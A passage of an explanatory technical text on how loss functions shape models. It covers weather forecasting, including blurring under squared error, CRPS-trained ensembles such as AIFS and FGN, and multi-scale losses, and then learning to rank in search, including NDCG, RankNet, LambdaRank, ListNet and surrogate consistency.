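In classification, the count of mistakes states the goal well but gives an optimiser no slope. In weather forecasting, squared error is smooth, quick to compute and easy to lower, but it is lowest for forecasts that are blurrier than any real weather. The first neural networks to rival conventional weather forecasts were trained on it. Some researchers have since altered squared error to stop the blurring. Others train models to produce many different forecasts for the same moment, called an *ensemble*, with a loss that scores the whole set.

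### Three best forecasts for the same day

Suppose that tomorrow brings 10 mm of rain with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. A forecaster who knows these odds but must give a single number $\hat{y}$ can work out the average loss of each candidate. Squared error and absolute error lead to the mean and the median, as before. The *quantile loss* puts different prices on forecasts that are too low and too high:

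$$\ell_q(y, \hat{y}) = \begin{cases} q\,(y - \hat{y}) & \text{if } y \ge \hat{y} \\ (1 - q)(\hat{y} - y) & \text{if } y < \hat{y} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, each millimetre the forecast is too low adds nine times as much to the loss as each millimetre it is too high. The average loss is lowest when the forecast is the 90% quantile, the smallest amount that the rain has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding. The table gives the average loss of three forecasts, with the lowest value for each loss in bold.

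| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 30 | **3** | 2.7 |
| 3 mm | **21** | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 mm | 70 | 7 | **0.7** |

The same knowledge can lead to a forecast of 3, 0 or 10 mm, depending on the loss function. Someone adding up a season's rain for a reservoir needs the 3 mm forecast, even though it is the only one of the three amounts that cannot fall that day, while someone whose cellar floods would rather hear 10 mm.

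In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argued that it makes no sense to request "a forecast" and then score it with whichever error measure is customary. He argued that whoever requests it should either disclose the loss function beforehand or name the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean, while another gave 0.05 every day. The second had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is the median, which was less than half the mean in this simulation. When the first forecaster gave the median instead, the error fell to 0.86.

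Percentage error was even more misleading. The best forecast under it in this simulation is as close to zero as possible, and the fixed guess scored about 18 times better than the true mean. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error.

Any other loss whose expected value is lowest at the mean would also give the 3 mm forecast. Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, all such losses have the form $\phi(y) - \phi(\hat{y}) - \phi'(\hat{y})(y - \hat{y})$ for some convex function $\phi$. Squared error is the case $\phi(u) = u^2$. Some summaries have no corresponding loss, including conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome among the worst few per cent, which is popular in finance.

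### The double penalty

Predicting the mean blurs a weather map. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring grid cells, with equal odds. A forecast that puts the storm in one cell is perfect half the time. The other half, it has a squared error of 100 in the cell where it missed the storm and another 100 in the cell where it wrongly predicted one. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. The forecast's total error averages 100, the same as for a forecast of no rain, while a forecast of 5 mm in both cells has a total error of 50. Minimising squared error therefore leads to a forecast of light rain in both cells, which will not occur.

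Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derived how much muting squared error encourages. Let the true value $Y$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the forecast $X$ have mean 0, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(X - Y)^2] = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma$$

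The derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is $2\sigma - 2\rho$, so for a positive correlation the error is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$, where it equals $1 - \rho^2$. To minimise squared error, a forecast should therefore vary less than the real weather unless it is perfect. At a correlation of 0.6, reducing the forecast's variability from a realistic $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 0.6$ lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.64. This adds no information, since it only multiplies the forecast by 0.6. If the correlation is below 0.5, a forecast with realistic variability does worse than predicting the long-term average every day, which has an error of 1.

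The formula also explains why fine detail disappears first. A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and its squared error is the sum of the errors at each length, so the argument applies to each length separately. Forecasters can predict the large waves many days ahead, but the small ones only a short time ahead. A model that minimises squared error therefore weakens the small waves most, and weakens them more the further ahead it forecasts.

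Subich and colleagues observed this in a coarse version of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and uses its own output as input for the next six. They tracked temperature waves about 400 km long during training. The network first flattened these waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. The amplitude stayed close to the correlation throughout.

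A blurred forecast can still be useful. GraphCast predicts the paths of hurricanes well because wind patterns thousands of kilometres across steer them, and it predicts those patterns well. The hurricanes themselves are much smaller, so blurring makes them too weak in the forecast. Five days ahead, GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian of 2022 within about 125 km of its true position but with unrealistically light winds.

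### An adjusted squared error

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that muting no longer pays. For waves of size $k$, let $a_k$ be their amplitude in the forecast, $b_k$ their amplitude in reality, and $c_k$ the correlation between the two patterns, which they call coherence. Squared error is then

$$\sum_k \Big[(a_k - b_k)^2 + 2\,a_k b_k\,(1 - c_k)\Big]$$

The term $(a_k - b_k)^2$ penalises waves of the wrong strength, and the rest penalises waves in the wrong place. The trouble is the factor $a_k b_k$. A model can lower the penalty for misplaced waves by shrinking $a_k$, without placing them any better. The adjusted loss replaces this factor:

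$$\sum_k \Big[(a_k - b_k)^2 + 2\max(a_k^2,\, b_k^2)\,(1 - c_k)\Big]$$

When the forecast waves are weaker than the real ones, the maximum is $b_k^2$, which the model cannot change, so muting only adds to the strength penalty. If the forecast waves are too strong, both terms grow. In the example with correlation 0.6, the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the muted one now scores $0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96$. Like squared error, the adjusted loss is zero only for a perfect forecast, and it has no settings to tune.

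The new loss is lowest when the forecast's features are at full strength, even if their correlation with the observed weather is zero. A model trained on it should therefore fill the map with small features that look plausible but whose positions can't be predicted. That suits a user who wants one realistic map but could mislead someone who reads each shower as a prediction.

To test the loss, Subich and colleagues continued training the public version of GraphCast on data from 2016 to 2021. They began with single six-hour steps and lengthened the forecasts in stages to 72 hours. This took 26.2 days on one graphics processor, or the equivalent on several, whereas training comparable models from scratch takes about a year. They tested the model on data from 2022.

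In five-day forecasts, the original network had lost a quarter of the energy in waves about 1,250 km long, and more in shorter ones. The retrained network kept its energy at small scales, but its long forecasts had too much energy in waves shorter than about 160 km. The paper describes this as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the first figure is based on missing detail and the second on excess noise. The retrained network clearly keeps finer detail, but these figures don't support a claim as precise as "eight times finer".

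Retraining improved the forecasts where blurring had harmed them. For the summer of 2022, the original network made tropical cyclones too weak, especially at longer range. The retrained network made them about as strong as they were in the analysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is the centre's best estimate of the actual weather. Errors in cyclone position did not change. Strong surface winds over North America became more realistic, while temperature extremes, which blurring had hardly affected, stayed the same.

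Subich and colleagues measured the retrained network's squared error on the average of nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and all predicted the same moment. The error was somewhat higher than the original network's at short range and lower at long range. They attribute part of the short-range increase to giving old and new forecasts equal weight. Averaging also blurs the sharp forecasts, which hides much of the error that sharpness adds. For a single forecast with a correlation of 0.6, the formula implies that restoring full strength raises the squared error by a quarter.

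### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster who may state the probability of rain no longer has to choose between 0, 3 and 10 mm. The loss must then be a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true chance of rain is 0.3, stating $p$ gives an expected score of $0.3(1 - p)^2 + 0.7p^2$, which has its minimum of 0.21 at $p = 0.3$. With the absolute difference, the expected score is $0.3 + 0.4p$, so a forecaster would minimise it by saying that rain is impossible.

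The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as millimetres of rain. Let $F(z)$ be the stated probability of at most $z$ mm, and $y$ the amount that falls. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\, dz$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if the rain was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every threshold. A forecaster who states the true odds in the example has $F(z) = 0.7$ for every $z$ from 0 up to 10. On a dry day the CRPS is $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$, on a wet day it is $10 \times 0.7^2 = 4.9$, and the average is 2.1. For a single-number forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so the best single number scores 3.

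Weather models usually express a distribution as an ensemble of $N$ forecasts, $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The CRPS then becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|$$

The *error term* on the left is the average distance of the members from the truth. The *spread term* on the right is half the average distance between members, and it lowers the score. If the spread term were left out, the best score would come from having every member predict the median. The spread term makes up for the error that differences between members add, when those differences match the real uncertainty.

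Subich and colleagues treated the nine staggered forecasts as an ensemble and used this score to check whether the detail they had restored was weather or noise. They also retrained GraphCast for the same length of time on plain squared error and on absolute error, so that extra training could not explain the results. The table shows the CRPS at five days, where lower is better. Meteorologists label heights by air pressure, with 850 hPa about 1.5 km up, 700 hPa about 3 km and 500 hPa about 5.5 km. Geopotential measures how high a given pressure lies.

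| Further training | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Adjusted squared error | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

More than half of the improvement in geopotential came from extra training alone. Absolute error did about as well as the adjusted loss on geopotential and temperature, and better on humidity and wind. Across the twelve combinations of these variables with lead times of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days, absolute error had the best score in eight and the adjusted loss in four. Only the adjusted loss kept the fine detail. That detail mostly did not worsen the score, but the reasons to prefer the adjusted loss are its sharper maps and stronger cyclones.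 Rain forecasts even got worse at short range. Subich and colleagues point out that rain is local and never negative, so waves describe it poorly.

### Training on two or four forecasts

A more direct approach is to train on the CRPS, as Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) did in *AIFS-CRPS* with a version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). At each training step, they run the network several times from the same starting weather, with different random numbers each time. These numbers change how signals are scaled inside the network, so each run produces a different forecast. The loss compares these forecasts with a single analysis of the actual weather, at every location and for every variable, and the optimiser adjusts the network using all the runs at once. As with GraphCast, training begins with single six-hour steps and works up to 72 hours.

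Running the model several times per training step takes a lot of computation, so Lang and colleagues used four members on a coarse grid, with points about 110 km apart, and only two on a grid of about 30 km. After training, the ensemble can have any number of members, because each one needs only another set of random numbers. The tests used 50 members.

With so few members, the ordinary CRPS gives the wrong answer. Suppose that each of two members independently predicts 10 mm with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, while the true chance is still 0.3. The average score is

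$$3 + 4p - 5p(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.1$. A model trained this way would predict rain a third as often as it should. With four members the best $p$ is about 0.23. The cause is that the sum of distances includes the distance of each member from itself, which is always zero, so the spread term comes out too small. The *fair* CRPS corrects this by dividing by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$. For two members the average score becomes $3 + 4p - 10p(1 - p)$, which has its minimum at $p = 0.3$. Its value there is 2.1, the same as for someone who states the true odds.

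The fair version has a flaw that is easiest to see with two members, where it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y| - |x_1 - x_2|\big)$$

If 10 mm of rain falls and one member predicts exactly 10 mm, the score is zero whether the other predicts 12 mm or 500 mm. The loss is therefore flat in the second member, and training on that example does not correct it. The score is also zero whenever the truth lies between the two members. This does not distort the average score, because the members use independent random numbers and so cannot be coordinated to fall on opposite sides of the truth. Members with large errors sometimes fall on the same side, and the score then penalises them. But any single example may provide no correction. Lang and colleagues add that networks often train with low-precision numbers, which makes exact matches more likely. With more than two members, the score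 is also zero when all but one are exactly right, however wrong the remaining one is.

Their remedy, the *almost fair* CRPS, mixes in a little of the ordinary score:

$$\text{afCRPS} = \alpha\,\text{fair CRPS} + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{CRPS}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

With two members, one of them exact and the other wrong by $d$, the ordinary CRPS is $d/4$, so the mixture is $0.0125\,d$. A member that is 490 mm too high now gives a loss of about 6, and the slope of the loss moves it back towards the correct value. The mixture also introduces a small bias. In the rain example, the best $p$ moves from 0.3 to about 0.295, a small change compared with a model's other errors.

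Lang and colleagues compared their 50-member ensemble with ECMWF's conventional one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a grid of about 9 km. Both ensembles made forecasts from the same starting conditions, on dates between February and September 2024. The new model scored 5–20% better for most variables above the surface. Its forecasts also kept realistic detail for ten days, whereas those from an AIFS model trained on squared error were visibly blurred by then. The comparison covers only one eight-month period, and the new model depends on the IFS for its starting conditions and much of its training data.

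The new model did worse than the IFS in the stratosphere, above about 16 km. Lang and colleagues think the weights chosen for the loss caused this. The fine-grid version weights each level in proportion to its air pressure, so an error at 50 hPa counts a twentieth as much as one at 1,000 hPa, near the ground.

Rain forecasts from the fine-grid version beat the IFS for about eight days and then fell behind, probably because the members had become too alike. For other variables, such as geopotential outside the tropics, the members differed too much. Lang and colleagues attribute this excess spread to starting conditions that ECMWF varies to suit the IFS, so the loss may not be the cause. Early versions developed spurious small ripples that grew during the forecast. The team suppressed them by smoothing the map that each six-hour step starts from.

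### What a score at each location misses

Both the ordinary and fair CRPS score each location separately, so they don't measure whether an ensemble correctly represents how rainfall in different places is related. Suppose two towns each have a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain, from a single front that will reach both or neither. One ensemble reflects this, while another gives each town the right odds but treats them as independent. Both have an expected CRPS of 2.5 in each town, although the second puts the chance of rain in both towns at 25% instead of 50%. An engineer who used the second ensemble to plan for floods on the river that drains both towns would underestimate the danger.

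Google DeepMind designed a network that makes such ensembles hard to produce. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FGN on the fair CRPS with two members, scoring every location separately. All the randomness in the some 87 million outputs of a six-hour step comes from just 32 numbers, which affect the whole globe at once. They speculate that, with so little freedom, the easiest way for the model to get every location right is to learn how the locations depend on each other, but they note that nothing guarantees this.

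The results support them so far. The team compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model that trains on whole maps and makes forecasts by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. GenCast uses squared error in training, as Subich and colleagues note, but its maps stay sharp because each run starts from different noise and ends at one possible outcome. Squared error therefore does not always blur the final forecast. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of combinations of variable, height and forecast range, by 6.5% on average. Some advantage was expected, because FGN was trained on CRPS. Stronger evidence is that FGN was also 8.7% better when the team averaged the forecasts over whole regions before scoring them, a test that an ensemble with the wrong links between places would fail. FGN's forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate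 as GenCast's two days ahead.

FGN is also much bigger than GenCast, with four separately trained networks of about 180 million parameters each, against 57 million in total. But a single smaller network trained only on six-hour steps still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so size does not explain all of the improvement. FGN produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster because it needs only one pass through the network for each step, where GenCast needs many. FGN also succeeded without the "almost fair" correction, which suggests that the flaw in the fair score does not prevent good forecasts in practice.

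Alet and colleagues reported several weaknesses. Some maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid, mostly in humidity at high altitude, which has a small weight in the loss. They suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few. Smooth variables such as geopotential contain a little too much energy at around 100 km. One training run produced a network whose forecasts became unstable. The team caught the fault by inspecting how energy was distributed across wavelengths, and had to replace the network.

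ECMWF changed the loss instead. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, split each map $z$ into a smoothed version $Dz$ and the remaining detail $z - Dz$, and score the two parts separately. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) writes the general version, which can use any number of scales and any suitable score, as a weighted sum. With two scales it is

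$$\zeta_1\, S(Dx,\, Dy) + \zeta_2\, S(x - Dx,\, y - Dy)$$

where $S$ is the score averaged over all locations, $x$ stands for the ensemble, $y$ for the truth, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are weights. If smoothing means averaging the two towns, the ensemble with the correct link still scores 2.5 on the average rainfall, but the independent one scores 3.125. The loss can now tell them apart.

Using two scales adds very little computation to training, and it lets designers target spurious ripples directly. But they must choose the scales and weights, and Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel say that different forecasting problems may need different ones. The method still scores each variable separately, so it does not directly check whether, say, wind and pressure are consistent with each other.

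### What forecasters run in late 2026

AIFS ENS, the ensemble model that grew out of this work, became operational on 1 July 2025 and runs beside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, though at a lower resolution. Version 2 followed on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the model produces 51 forecasts for the next 15 days, four times a day, and is trained on the multi-scale loss instead of the almost fair CRPS at single locations. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues say the new loss also replaces the smoothing that earlier versions needed to counter ripples. They report fewer artefacts, but these improvements cannot be credited to the loss alone, because the upgrade also changed the network's connections and ruled out impossible values such as negative rain.

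ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and three other experimental models on the day of the upgrade. It kept the IFS, which still supplies AIFS's starting conditions. A better loss does not protect a model against changes in those inputs. Clare and colleagues found that a change to the IFS analysis raised the old AIFS's errors in forecasting temperature near the ground by up to 20%, until they retrained it on data from the new version of the IFS.

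Google has moved on from the FGN of the 2025 paper. It launched WeatherNext 2 in November 2025, and *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a successor that supplies forecasts to Search, Gemini and Maps. WeatherNext 3 starts a new forecast every hour from live satellite data. Google claims up to 50% lower Brier scores and CRPS for rain than physics-based forecasts. These are Google's own best-case figures, and a good CRPS is not enough to tell which loss a model was trained on.

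ECMWF still publishes a single machine-learned forecast, AIFS Single, whose early versions were trained on squared error. Clare and colleagues say that version 2's forecasts look somewhat less smooth and represent rising and sinking air more realistically, but that these improvements did not lead directly to better verification scores. This is unsurprising, because the double penalty can give a sharper, more realistic forecast a higher squared error.

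## Search ranking: training when the quality measure moves in jumps

Search engineers usually judge a model by a measure that depends only on the order of its results. The measure stays constant as the model's scores change, then jumps when two results swap places. An optimiser therefore has no useful slope to follow, whereas squared error has a slope wherever a weather model's forecast is wrong. One of the most successful solutions is to write down the gradient directly, without first writing a loss.

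### NDCG

A ranking model scores every result for a query, and the search engine sorts them by score. For training, people label each result for relevance, often from 0 to 4, and a label of $y$ earns a gain of $2^y - 1$. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) divides each gain by a discount that grows down the list, adds them up, and divides the total by maxDCG, the highest total that any order could reach:

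$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{\text{maxDCG}} \sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{2^{y_r} - 1}{\log_2(1 + r)}$$

Here $y_r$ is the label of the result at rank $r$. The top result counts in full, the second at 63% and the tenth at 29%. This discount gives higher scores to rankings that put relevant results near the top, where people start reading. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.

Suppose documents A, B and C have gains of 3, 1 and 0, and the model scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0. The order is C, A, B, so the discounted total is $0 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 2.393$. The best order, A, B, C, would give 3.631, so NDCG is 0.659. Raising A's score by 0.05 doesn't change NDCG, because A stays second. Raising it by 0.11 instead puts A first, and NDCG jumps to 0.964. *ScoreStop* (2026) describes the loss $1 - \text{NDCG}$ as piecewise constant, with jumps where two scores are equal. The loss is flat between jumps, like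 the count of mistakes in classification.

### RankNet and the bottom of the list

RankNet, a method from 2005, compares results in pairs. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, sets out how it works. Whenever result $i$ has a higher label than result $j$, the pair adds

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

to the loss, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores. This is the logistic loss applied to a difference between two scores. Its slope pushes $s_i$ up and $s_j$ down with equal force, $1/(1 + e^{s_i - s_j})$, which is larger the more badly the model has misordered the pair.

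RankNet therefore minimises a smooth version of the number of misordered pairs, and each pair counts the same wherever it appears in the list. In a list of 1,000 results, 98% of all pairs lie entirely below the first ten, where few people look. Burges gives an example in which moving the top result down three places and a lower relevant result up five reduces the number of misordered pairs from 13 to 11. Those counts fit a list whose two relevant results move from ranks 1 and 15 to ranks 4 and 10. If both have a gain of 1, NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44 even though fewer pairs are misordered.

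### LambdaRank: a gradient without a loss

An optimiser never uses the value of a loss, only its slopes. LambdaRank takes advantage of this by prescribing a slope for each score:

1. Score all the results for a query with the current model and sort them.
2. For each pair with different labels, compute RankNet's force and multiply it by $|\Delta\text{NDCG}|$, the amount by which NDCG would change if the two results swapped places.
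3. For each result, add the upward forces and subtract the downward ones. Burges calls the total the result's $\lambda$.
4. Pass the $\lambda$s back through the model by the chain rule, as if they were the slopes of a loss, and adjust the parameters.

The table shows the forces for A, B and C at their original scores.

| Pair, more relevant first | RankNet force | NDCG change from a swap | LambdaRank force |
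|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.525 | 0.305 | 0.160 |
| B and C | 0.690 | 0.138 | 0.095 |
| A and B | 0.332 | 0.072 | 0.024 |

RankNet gives the largest gradient to the pair B and C because their scores are furthest out of order. LambdaRank gives the largest gradient to A and C, the pair whose swap would improve NDCG most. The sort happens before step 2, so the jumps it causes never enter the derivative.

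A set of prescribed slopes may not be the gradient of any loss. Burges gives the example of a slope of 1 in the direction of $x$ and a slope of $x$ in the direction of $y$. No function has both, because the first slope would have to change with $y$ as fast as the second changes with $x$, but the first is constant. While the order of results stays the same, the $\lambda$s are the gradient of RankNet's loss with a fixed weight on each pair. When the order changes, the weights change too, so there may be no single loss whose gradient matches the $\lambda$s for every order.

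Burges and his collaborators instead tested by experiment whether training had reached a peak of NDCG. They nudged a trained model's parameters in random directions and measured NDCG over many queries. If NDCG falls in all 459 directions tried, there is 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. Burges reports that LambdaRank optimises NDCG in this sense, and that optimising other measures requires changing only $\Delta$. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) does this in finance, weighting pairs by the change in a rank correlation. LambdaMART, which applies the method to decision trees, was part of the system that won the main track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking contest.

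### What LambdaRank minimises

Eight years later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, supplied a loss. They treat the ranking as a hidden variable that depends on the scores, and show that LambdaRank alternates between two steps, sorting the results to fix the weights and then lowering the weighted loss

$$\sum_{y_i > y_j} |\Delta\text{NDCG}_{ij}| \, \log_2\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

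The paper identifies this as expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that provably settles at a local minimum. That guarantee does not seem to apply here. If B scores 0.7 instead of 0.2, the order is still C, A, B and the loss is 0.559. Raising A from 0.9 to 1.01 lowers the loss to 0.530 if the weights stay fixed. But A has now overtaken C, and updating the weights for the new order brings the loss to 0.566, higher than at the start, even though NDCG has risen from 0.659 to 0.964. The usual proof assumes that a step which lowers the loss with the hidden variable held fixed also lowers it overall, which is not true here. In practice, the training curves in the paper do level off.

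Wang and colleagues also proved that, apart from terms fixed by the current order, the loss is an upper bound on a quantity that is at least as large as the shortfall in NDCG. This bound on the shortfall is loose. For a single relevant result at rank 10, the shortfall is 0.71 and the quantity is 1.65.

They derived a tighter bound, in which a pair's weight depends on the distance $d$ between the two ranks:

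$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1 + d)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(2 + d)}$$

Oddly, this weighting treats neighbours at ranks 50 and 51 the same as neighbours at ranks 1 and 2, before multiplying by the difference in gain. LambdaRank gives the lower pair less than 1/400 of the weight it gives the top pair. For NDCG@5, Wang and colleagues drop every pair in which neither result is in the top five, which removes most of the effect. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*, call this truncation an unsound heuristic and derive replacements.

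### Softmax losses and approximate ranks

A *listwise* loss treats all the results for a query together. ListNet, the best-known example, turns both labels and scores into shares that add up to 1, and Bruch, Wang and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, describe its loss as the cross-entropy between the two:

$$-\sum_i \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

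The slope of the loss for each score is that score's share minus its label's share. With labels of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the slope is −0.281 for A and −0.054 for B, so the loss pushes both scores up, but A's more strongly. The loss doesn't compare pairs, so the time needed to compute it grows in proportion to the length of the list.

If a query has one relevant result, $i$, and the target puts all its weight on it, this loss is $\log \sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}$. Every result ranked at or above $i$ adds at least 1 to the sum, so the loss is at least the logarithm of $i$'s rank. A loss below $\log 2$, or 0.693, therefore guarantees that the relevant result comes first.

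Other methods keep the formula for NDCG and smooth the ranks. A result's rank is 1 plus the number of results that score higher, and each "scores higher" can become a sigmoid $\sigma$:

$$\text{rank}_i \approx 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

*Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (2023) credits this approach, ApproxNDCG, to Qin and colleagues (2010). With $\tau = 0.1$, the approximate NDCG of the first example is 0.708, and raising A's score by 0.05 now increases it to 0.732. SoftRank, an earlier method, adds Gaussian noise to the scores and averages NDCG over the resulting rankings.

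As with any smoothed jump, a smaller $\tau$ gives more accuracy but less reach. At 0.1, the sigmoid that compares B with C, 0.8 apart, has a slope of 0.003, so B gets almost no push even though it is badly misplaced. *Optimize What You Evaluate With* (2020) traces limits of direct optimisation to the plain sigmoid's gradients and modifies them by hand, which brings the method closer to LambdaRank. Smoothed metrics are also non-convex, and Wang and colleagues warn that training on them easily gets stuck at a local optimum. Even so, Jagerman and colleagues report that by 2022 the most popular losses for neural rankers were softmax and a version of ApproxNDCG with added noise.

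### Comparisons on data

The newest comparison is small. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a collection of a million film ratings, using three losses. Cross-entropy is computed for each film separately, BPR uses the same pairwise formula as RankNet, and ListNet is listwise. AUC is the probability that a relevant film scores above an irrelevant one, and Recall@10 is the share of relevant films that reach the top ten.

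| Training loss | AUC | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.9047 | 0.1574 | 0.2140 |
| BPR | 0.9212 | 0.1871 | 0.2349 |
| ListNet | 0.9207 | 0.1935 | 0.2434 |

ListNet scores about 4% higher than BPR on NDCG@10 and almost the same on AUC, as one would expect if BPR optimises the ordering across the whole list. The paper gives no error bars, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

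In 2018, Wang and colleagues ran a more thorough test on web-search data from Yahoo and two Microsoft collections, WEB10K and WEB30K. They trained decision trees in two software packages, RankLib and LightGBM, and also tried mixing LambdaRank's weights with those from the tighter bound. The table gives NDCG@5 on test queries, in per cent.

| Software and loss | Yahoo | WEB10K | WEB30K |
|---|---|---|---|
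| RankLib, LambdaRank | 70.36 | 42.19 | 44.12 |
| RankLib, tighter bound | 70.63 | 43.19 | 44.94 |
| RankLib, mixture | 70.72 | 42.99 | 44.82 |
| LightGBM, LambdaRank | 75.40 | 49.00 | 50.74 |
| LightGBM, tighter bound | 74.78 | 49.22 | 50.08 |
| LightGBM, mixture | 75.70 | 49.25 | 51.21 |

Changing the software improved the WEB30K result by 6.6 points with the same loss, partly because LightGBM grew much larger trees. Changing the loss never gained more than 1 point on any of the three collections. In LightGBM, the tighter bound did worse than LambdaRank on two of them because it overfitted. With the tree settings tuned for LambdaRank, the tighter bound reached an NDCG@5 of 98.7% on the WEB30K training queries, against LambdaRank's 64.2%. A loss closer to the metric also fits the noise in the training data more closely. In RankLib, a loss that Wang and colleagues derived from a different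 measure, the average position of relevant results, scored 44.69% on WEB30K and also beat LambdaRank, so matching the loss to the metric evidently explains only part of these differences.

### Which measures have a consistent convex surrogate

Squared error is a consistent loss for NDCG when the model is trained to predict each result's normalised gain, which is its gain divided by maxDCG. Relevance is often uncertain, since two people may label the same results differently, so the best order is the one with the highest expected NDCG. An order's expected NDCG is the sum of the expected normalised gains, each divided by the discount at its rank, and sorting by expected normalised gain maximises this sum. A model trained with squared error learns to predict that expected gain.

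ListNet's usual loss is not consistent with NDCG. Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang studied the NDCG consistency of listwise losses in a 2011 paper. Suppose 60% of people label result X as 1 and result Y as 0, while the other 40% label X as 0 and Y as 4. Putting X first gives an expected NDCG of 0.85, and putting Y first gives 0.78. But ListNet's average target is 0.45 for X and 0.55 for Y, so a perfectly trained model puts Y first. Using normalised gains as the target removes the inconsistency, but it may not improve the search engine. Y is exactly what 40% of people want and X is barely relevant to the rest, but NDCG doesn't reflect this difference because it divides each person's gains by that person's own maximum.

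In 2012 theorists proved that three other popular measures have no consistent convex surrogate: the number of misordered pairs; average precision, which averages the precision at each relevant result; and expected reciprocal rank, which models someone who reads down the list until satisfied. The problem first appeared with pairs, when *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) found that many commonly used losses were inconsistent even in low-noise settings.

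Duchi and colleagues' argument about pairwise losses uses three items. Suppose 100 people compare P with R, and 60 prefer P. Ten others compare Q with R and all prefer Q, and one more person prefers P to Q. The order P, Q, R contradicts 40 of these judgements, the fewest possible. With the logistic loss, however, the best scores put P only 0.44 above R and Q 2.35 above R, so Q comes first. A convex loss penalises each contradicted judgement increasingly heavily as the gap between the scores widens, so the 40 votes for R over P keep P's score close to R's. No votes favour R over Q, so Q's score can rise further above R's until the single vote for P over Q limits it. Duchi and colleagues show that a convex pairwise loss can fail in this way even if, as here, the net vote between P and R exceeds all the other votes combined.

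Cancelling opposing votes before training would fix this example, since only a net 20 votes for P over R would remain. Duchi and colleagues later proposed a more general way to aggregate preferences before fitting a model.

Finding the best order under NDCG requires only one number per item, its expected normalised gain, whereas the other three measures can require more. Under average precision, for example, the value of a result also depends on which other results are relevant. If a query such as "jaguar" could refer to a car or an animal, either all the car pages are relevant or none are, and a separate probability for each page cannot capture that. When relevance is yes or no and independent between items, sorting by the probability of relevance is best under all four measures.

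### From one metric to another

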